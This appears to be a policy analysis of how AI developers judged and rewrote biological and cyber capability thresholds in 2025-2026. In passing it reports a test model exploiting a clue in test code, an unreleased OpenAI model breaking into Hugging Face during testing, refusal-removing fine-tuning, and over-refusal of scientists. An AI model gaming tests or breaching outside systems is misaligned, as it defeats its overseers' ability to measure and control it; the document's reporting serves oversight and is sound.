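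| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Below High | Found, after adversarial training |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 as a precaution | Carried over from Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version (OpenAI) | High | Presumed |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | ASL-3, below CBRN-4 | ASL-3 based on "demonstrated capabilities", CBRN-4 ruled out with doubts |
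| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | High, below Critical | High presumed, Critical found not reached |

Google DeepMind's finding about Deep Think was more definite than OpenAI's about GPT-5, but it concerned an alert level set below the capability threshold itself.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains why Opus 4.1 needed no new assessment. Anthropic's policy required one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed, which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in training and technique. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, though Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway. The rule is sensible for a small update, but it left the doubt about Opus 4 unresolved. The two models are not independent pieces of evidence, because both rely on the same uncertain assessment.

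By November, ASL-3 had become the starting point for Anthropic's leading models, and the company's conclusions no longer included the question it had left open in May. Anthropic placed Opus 4.5 under ASL-3 because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities", and its conclusions on weapons covered only the next threshold, CBRN-4.

### An open-weight model below High

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an exception. The company planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

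The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser. The retrained model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. It was about level with o3 on tests run with SecureBio, and well short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High even after this training.

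OpenAI tested gpt-oss more aggressively than many of the models it designated, trying to add dangerous capabilities as well as remove refusals. Its comparison with o3 was weaker evidence. OpenAI had never explained how far o3 was below High, so showing that gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 left the same uncertainty about gpt-oss. Anthropic's rule would have required OpenAI to show that gpt-oss was far enough below the threshold, and a near tie with o3 would probably not have shown that.

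OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most tests, another open-weight model scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This comparison is a fair argument that the release did little extra harm, but it doesn't help decide whether gpt-oss was High, because OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

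The commercial consequences also differed. Designating GPT-5 meant applying safeguards that OpenAI already had, whereas designating gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release, because no comparable safeguard works on a downloaded model. This is a good reason to want an outside check on determinations that a model is below a threshold, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI's determination was wrong.

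### Designation inflation

The more models receive a label, the less people learn from it about any one of them. This effect could be called designation inflation, by analogy with grade inflation in schools. It can be measured using information theory, in which a message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. One bit is the amount someone learns from a fair coin toss.

If developers designate one new model in ten, learning that a particular model is designated provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. If they designate nine in ten, it provides log₂(10/9), or about 0.15, bits, less than a twentieth as much.

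In the second case, the surprising result is a model without a designation, and that result now carries the 3.3 bits. The average across all models is about 0.47 bits per determination in both cases, and it falls to zero only when every model gets the same result. A regulator who sees mostly designated models should therefore look most closely at the exceptions, such as gpt-oss.

These figures measure how surprising a designation is, not whether it is correct. If nine in ten models really could help a novice build a weapon, then nine in ten should be designated. But designations can also become more common because tests stop distinguishing between models, or because developers have little reason to lift a precaution once it is in place. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the designation alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

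### Saturated tests and precautions that stay

According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran four tests for High capability and set a threshold for each based on human experts' scores. The card also reports an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals do not make a model look less capable than it is.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
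|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing faulty published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra scored above the line on three of the four tests and should be designated High as a precaution. But it suspects that the hands-on knowledge test and the test with unpublished protocols are saturated, and it may retire both. Astra would then be above the line on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other. Without the adjustment, Astra also scored below the median expert's 42 per cent at repairing published protocols, as ChatGPT agent had in July 2025.

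On the hands-on knowledge test, the adjustment lifted Astra over the line. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI credited it with 16 more that it had refused or answered only in part. Under this method, a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and attributes most of the large jumps in adjusted scores to safety training. For the tests of Critical capability, it also used a version of Astra trained not to refuse. Running that version on these 60 questions would show how many of the 16 the model can answer.

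OpenAI has at least said that laboratory research on uplift could change its conclusion, but such research is slow. One large laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so keeping a precaution is much easier than proving it unnecessary.

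According to the same account, models now beat experts on most biology tests, so companies can no longer use those tests to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

The trial is the best public evidence on whether the designated models had the feared capability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

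The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had designated weeks earlier, and OpenAI's o3. Participants could also use GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 after their release in August. None of the models had safety classifiers running, so the trial came close to testing the biological capabilities that the designations concerned.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to suggest that the models made people perform worse.

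Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Their statistical model gives a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so the data are compatible with models somewhat lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion figures, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

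Other results also suggested that models helped modestly. Of the participants with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The upper end of the interval, 2.62, is just below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its acquisition trial. This does not clear Opus 4, because Anthropic scored written plans, while this trial counted finished laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

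The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had designed it expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for help.

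Even so, METR's account reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the trial. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the group with models to succeed. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

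### Evidence since the trial

Models helped novices much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as they could have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

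One explanation for the gap is that novices lack manual laboratory skill, often called tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that bad advice also contributed. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with models as requesting the right fragments in the DNA assembly task. Only 12 of them finished, which made a lack of laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

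Many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right fragments and a suitable method. If 12 of the 29 finished, the success rate at the bench was about 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for all 56. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But choosing fragments is done on a computer, and the analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

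*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' lack of experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the novices working without a model managed to grow cells.

This evidence suggests that capability has increased since mid-2025, but not by how much. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A finding that mid-2025 models gave little help is weak evidence about Astra, and the reanalysis is a forecast of what a new trial might find. The trial author writing for METR proposes running a new trial about every six months. That plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which is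 possible for Astra but not for model weights that people have already downloaded.

### A dull signal or a common floor

Critics of routine designation can point to the burden on legitimate biologists, who ask many of the same questions as an attacker would. METR expects wrongly refused scientific questions to matter more as models become more useful to science. The published figures do not show how often this happens. Opus 4.1 refused only 0.08 per cent of harmless requests in Anthropic's general test, but a virologist who needs help with a failed experiment is likely to meet more refusals than the average user. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a scientist flagged by mistake gets less help than other users.

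Vetted access can reduce that burden. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes an AI Biosecurity Lab that the United Kingdom set up in autumn 2026 with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its most advanced Gemini models. This helps scientists a company or government has approved, but a small laboratory without such connections could still face the ordinary filters.

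The defence of routine designation is that a capability threshold exists mainly to trigger safeguards, not to rank models by danger. Building codes similarly require smoke alarms in nearly every home, even though an alarm reveals little about the risk of fire in a particular house. Widely adopted safeguards also make it harder for an attacker to switch to a less careful company. Because good filters take months to build, METR advises developers to put them into use before a trial shows an urgent need. Experience with real users should then reduce false refusals.

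The case for the floor of required safeguards is stronger, provided that nobody treats the label as a finding, because a false alarm still does much less harm than a missed danger. But a lawmaker who wanted only the floor wouldn't need a designation for each model. A law could require these safeguards for every model above a general level of ability unless its developer showed they were unnecessary, though this would still leave a gap for open-weight models.

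Developers could then save detailed determinations for the higher thresholds, where a label is still rare, though these determinations are becoming difficult too. Astra fell short of OpenAI's cutoffs on all four of its current tests for Critical capability. It scored 0.528 on predicting how well modified viruses package their genes, against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI calls these cutoffs preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had picked up a clue to the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

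Anthropic had similar trouble with Opus 4.5. In a trial with experts, the model helped participants considerably more than its predecessors had, but their protocols would still have failed because of errors. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CBRN-4 but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked. Much of its doubt concerned state weapons programmes, and better tests of the model would not resolve it, because restrictions on information limited what Anthropic could learn about how those programmes work and what help they would need.

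## How developers rewrote their thresholds after the first determinations, September 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy three months after its uneasy decision that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the CBRN-4 threshold. It was also finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed higher thresholds in other fields. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer required it to prove that a model was far enough below a threshold. Google DeepMind had revised its own framework in September 2025, and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026.

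### The end of the unconditional promise to pause

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that promise with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it recommends the whole industry do at each threshold. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

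Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. A model that crossed only a biological threshold would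 trigger neither commitment.

The first condition will rarely hold. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave the change qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. The paper adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies react. The AI commentator thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

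GovAI assumes that Anthropic would have abandoned the old promise under pressure, which is plausible but untested. Even a promise that a company might break has some value because outsiders can see when the company breaks it, and the new text contains much less for them to check.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 of its policy made explicit in April 2026. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model from that month to January, a delay Mathur puts at six weeks or more. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment first. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost voluntarily, but it is a weak precedent because nothing in the policy indicates when the company would do so again.

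### Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps

Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report estimates how much risk remains after safeguards, states whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If that explanation depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

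This is more informative than a label because readers can see how Anthropic combines a model's capability with its safeguards. Outside review is not always required. Anthropic must obtain it when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, it must also do so whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, though that review can be private. METR reviewed the company's risk reporting and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

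In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable, and it grades itself against them. One goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the method with the rewards it had offered for attacks on its biological classifiers between April and September. The goal is much more specific than most of the thresholds, but the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", so missing one would not stop a release.

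### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to CB-1 and CB-2

The rewrite also replaced Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. The new ones, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps that wording and appears to be the latest version.

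| Threshold | What the model can do | How Anthropic decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3, 2025 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Treats the model as over the line unless it can show that the model is far enough below | ASL-3 protections |
| CB-1, from February 2026 | Give the same people significant help with chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives its own judgement, with reasons | ASL-3 protections or better |
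| CBRN-4, 2025 | Substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources | As for CBRN-3 | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic expected to need but had not specified |
| CB-2, February 2026 | Significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | As for CB-1 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
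| CB-2, from May 2026 | Stand in for a world-leading specialist, from designing a novel weapon to releasing it, with results at least comparable to COVID-19 | As for CB-1 | As in February |

CB-1 is close to CBRN-3, but it drops nuclear and radiological weapons. It also drops the fixed comparison with the online resources of 2023, so the meaning of "significantly" could change over time.

The new CB-2 is more specific. Its footnotes describe a well-resourced team as one with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help that chatbots could already give that year does not count towards the threshold.

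According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic presented the May change in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because under the February wording a model had to give significant help to meet the threshold, and it now has to be able to replace a rare expert throughout the whole process, which is a much higher bar. The new wording is stricter in one respect, since a weapon now has to be only about as destructive as COVID-19 to count.

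Anthropic also weakened the consequence of crossing the higher threshold, and now promises only to extend protections of roughly the existing strength to more uses. It still recommends that developers at CB-2 protect their models from well-resourced attackers, probably at the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it has not committed to following that recommendation itself.

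### Mythos 5 and the two meanings of uplift

Anthropic's findings about CB-1, the lower threshold, became firmer in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of the company's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model's specific advice saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is indirect, because CB-1 concerns people with only basic training. In June, according to gentic.news, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2.

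In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This wording is very close to the February description of CB-2, which Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier, so the decision on CB-2 looks odd at first.

The two statements are consistent under the May wording. Suppose a well-funded team has a 5 per cent chance of developing a novel weapon alone, a 15 per cent chance with the model, and a 40 per cent chance with a world-leading specialist. The model triples the team's chances, which is significant uplift by any ordinary standard. But it adds only 10 percentage points, while the specialist would add 35, so it is a poor substitute.

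The example also shows a flaw in the new threshold, since a model can add a great deal of danger and remain below it. CB-2 measures how close the model comes to the expert, but the public cares about how much more likely an attack becomes. A threefold increase could be intolerable even if an expert would have helped more.

Mythos 5 might not have crossed the February version of the threshold, which also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The uplift Anthropic found may not have extended to weapons that destructive. Assessing the model under both wordings would have shown whether the change affected the result.

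The decision affected users less than it might have, because Anthropic introduced protections in response to both thresholds, much as it had protected Opus 4 without a finding. But a regulator who read only the finding would have learned that Mythos 5 was "below CB-2" and missed the warning about significant uplift.

gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement now push developers towards the answer "not crossed". Good tests of whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist are scarce, so a developer that needs evidence of the capability will often lack it. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, missing evidence counted in favour of protection. gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels, which would require action on early signs. Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts already work in a similar way.

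### A threshold that Anthropic met before any model did

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research even more often. Under the February 2026 version, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

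In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Progress must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase.

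On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

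Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading and the card is about one model. But the policy attaches its consequences to models. Anthropic's promises to delay apply to a highly capable model that it has or "will imminently develop", so a forecast could trigger them. The automatic duty to obtain outside review applies only when a Risk Report covers such a model, and it is less clear that a forecast could trigger that duty.

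Some outside evidence supported the decision. METR had published an analysis on 5 November, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The threshold uses a different comparison. Anthropic also redacted much of the analysis, so other researchers cannot fully check it.

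### Google DeepMind and OpenAI turn to safety cases

Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company already required safety cases before general release, and the new framework extended them to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

OpenAI had a stronger reason to look beyond public releases, because in July 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August. The company said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Another reason for the rewrite was that its Astra model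 might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

It was also unclear who would apply the new rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by early December 2026, though it had described parts of its approach in two posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still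 working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

OpenAI published the second post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said its safety cases would require stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training and would slow its releases. Most of the post covers monitoring and containing models during research, internal use and public release.

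Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work would complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

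None of this changed the wording of OpenAI's biological thresholds. The company still applied its High and Critical thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in September. The posts also don't explain how OpenAI will treat a model when it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, a case its 2025 text did not cover.

All three companies were giving safety cases or similar arguments a larger role. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. In a safety case, the developer has to show that the whole system is safe enough, which is closer to what the public needs to know. But such arguments are harder to turn into a shared limit, because each is specific to one company's model, staff and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether each one is adequate.

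### Whether others can rely on a line that its author can move

Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the 20 months to May 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online with a log of changes, so others can cite a dated text. If a legislature copied the May 2026 wording of CB-2 into a statute, the statute would keep that wording even if Anthropic later revised its policy, whereas the states that enforce each developer's current framework enforce the revisions too.

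Findings are hard to compare once a threshold has been rewritten. "Below CB-2" meant something different in June 2026 than it had in March, so comparing the two findings could suggest that a later model was no more dangerous, when in fact it stayed below CB-2 only because the threshold had changed.

Some state laws require developers to follow their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to make such changes to their most demanding promises without changing the text that a state can enforce. Anthropic says it handles statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and says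 its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements.

The case for letting developers revise their thresholds is that they learn from applying them. Anthropic wrote its first biological thresholds before it had a model that was hard to judge, and the phrase "significantly help" proved too vague for difficult cases. Its current CB-2 threshold specifies the team, the task and the comparison. Four months after making its AI research threshold harder to meet, Anthropic also found that it had met it. A company that revised its thresholds only to avoid meeting them would not have made that finding.

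The timing of other revisions supports the suspicion that developers changed their rules for convenience. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, dropped its burden of proof two weeks after admitting that the AI research threshold was hard to rule out, and raised the bar for CB-2 two weeks before judging Mythos 5 to be below it. The timing is not conclusive, because honest corrections would also cluster around releases, when developers have to apply a threshold to a difficult model and are most likely to notice its flaws.

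A better test is whether the old wording would have led to a different determination. After any revision, developers could assess the next model under both versions and publish the results. This would take little extra work because they would already have most of the evidence, and a regulator could require it.

The wording changes seem mostly to reflect what developers learned, even where the new line is too permissive, but the changes to the burden of proof and the promise to pause do not. Anthropic justified ending that promise mainly by pointing to competition, not with evidence that biological weapons were less dangerous or that its safeguards worked better than expected. A law binding every developer would largely remove that competitive pressure. A legislature could therefore adopt the more precise description of CB-2 and restore the 2025 rule that a developer must act unless it can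 show that its model is far enough below the line.

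## Cyber determinations from High to Critical, 2026

OpenAI's biological designations stayed precautionary, but it reached a firmer conclusion about cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra met the threshold for Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated at that level. Two days later, the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, with the most advanced hacking functions restricted.

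### What High and Critical mean for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (decently defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI expected the main harm to be many more attacks of existing kinds.

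Critical covers new kinds of danger, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can plan and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

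These definitions mostly concern what a model can do by itself, whereas High in biology concerns how much it helps a novice. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that a model might make human hackers far more productive before it automated anything, and so be dangerous while still below High. Astra reached Critical, which the critique described as sounding "extremely high", less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition.

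### The sequence from February to September

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Precaution | Safeguards for High |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out for Astra | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Stricter controls, and a pause in Astra work that did not meet them |
| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Further tests, including attacks on real software in a laboratory | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
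| 3 September | Release of Astra | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | Restricted access to advanced cyber functions |

OpenAI expected the first of these determinations. Its models' best reported score in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that the company treated as High, and its launch was later the subject of a legal complaint. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* presented the precautionary classification as an achievement.

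OpenAI then applied the High label to more models, as it had in biology. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as the first general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for High cyber capability. By September, OpenAI had retired two of the tests it had used to assess that level because they were saturated.

In August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and it told the public the next day. The company compared this with its June 2025 warning about biology, but this time the consequences for its own research were much greater. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

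It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But for a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued with smaller runs, and on 28 August restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It announced the Critical finding four days later.

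The company can argue that its duty to halt had ended because it had put adequate requirements in place by then. But its September announcement gave only general aims, such as safeguards that must "robustly prevent" malicious use, and the promised update to the framework was not ready. Outsiders therefore had no detailed Critical standard to check the restart against.

The threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown. OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the break-in at Hugging Face, before it had doubts about Astra's level.

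### The evidence about Astra

OpenAI used automated tests, attacks supervised by its own experts, and tests by Irregular, an AI security company. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets resembling software in OpenAI's systems | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench, analysing 262 programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
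| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 | 9 |

Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorised some of them during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

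The experts' tests bear most directly on the definition. The experts set Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra took over a computer through a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

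These results are impressive, but the definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described two in detail. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* emphasises the sharp improvement over Sol, but that improvement does not show that Astra meets a fixed threshold. The two sets of testers may have got different results against hardened targets because they defined "hardened" differently or gave Astra different amounts of time and computing power.

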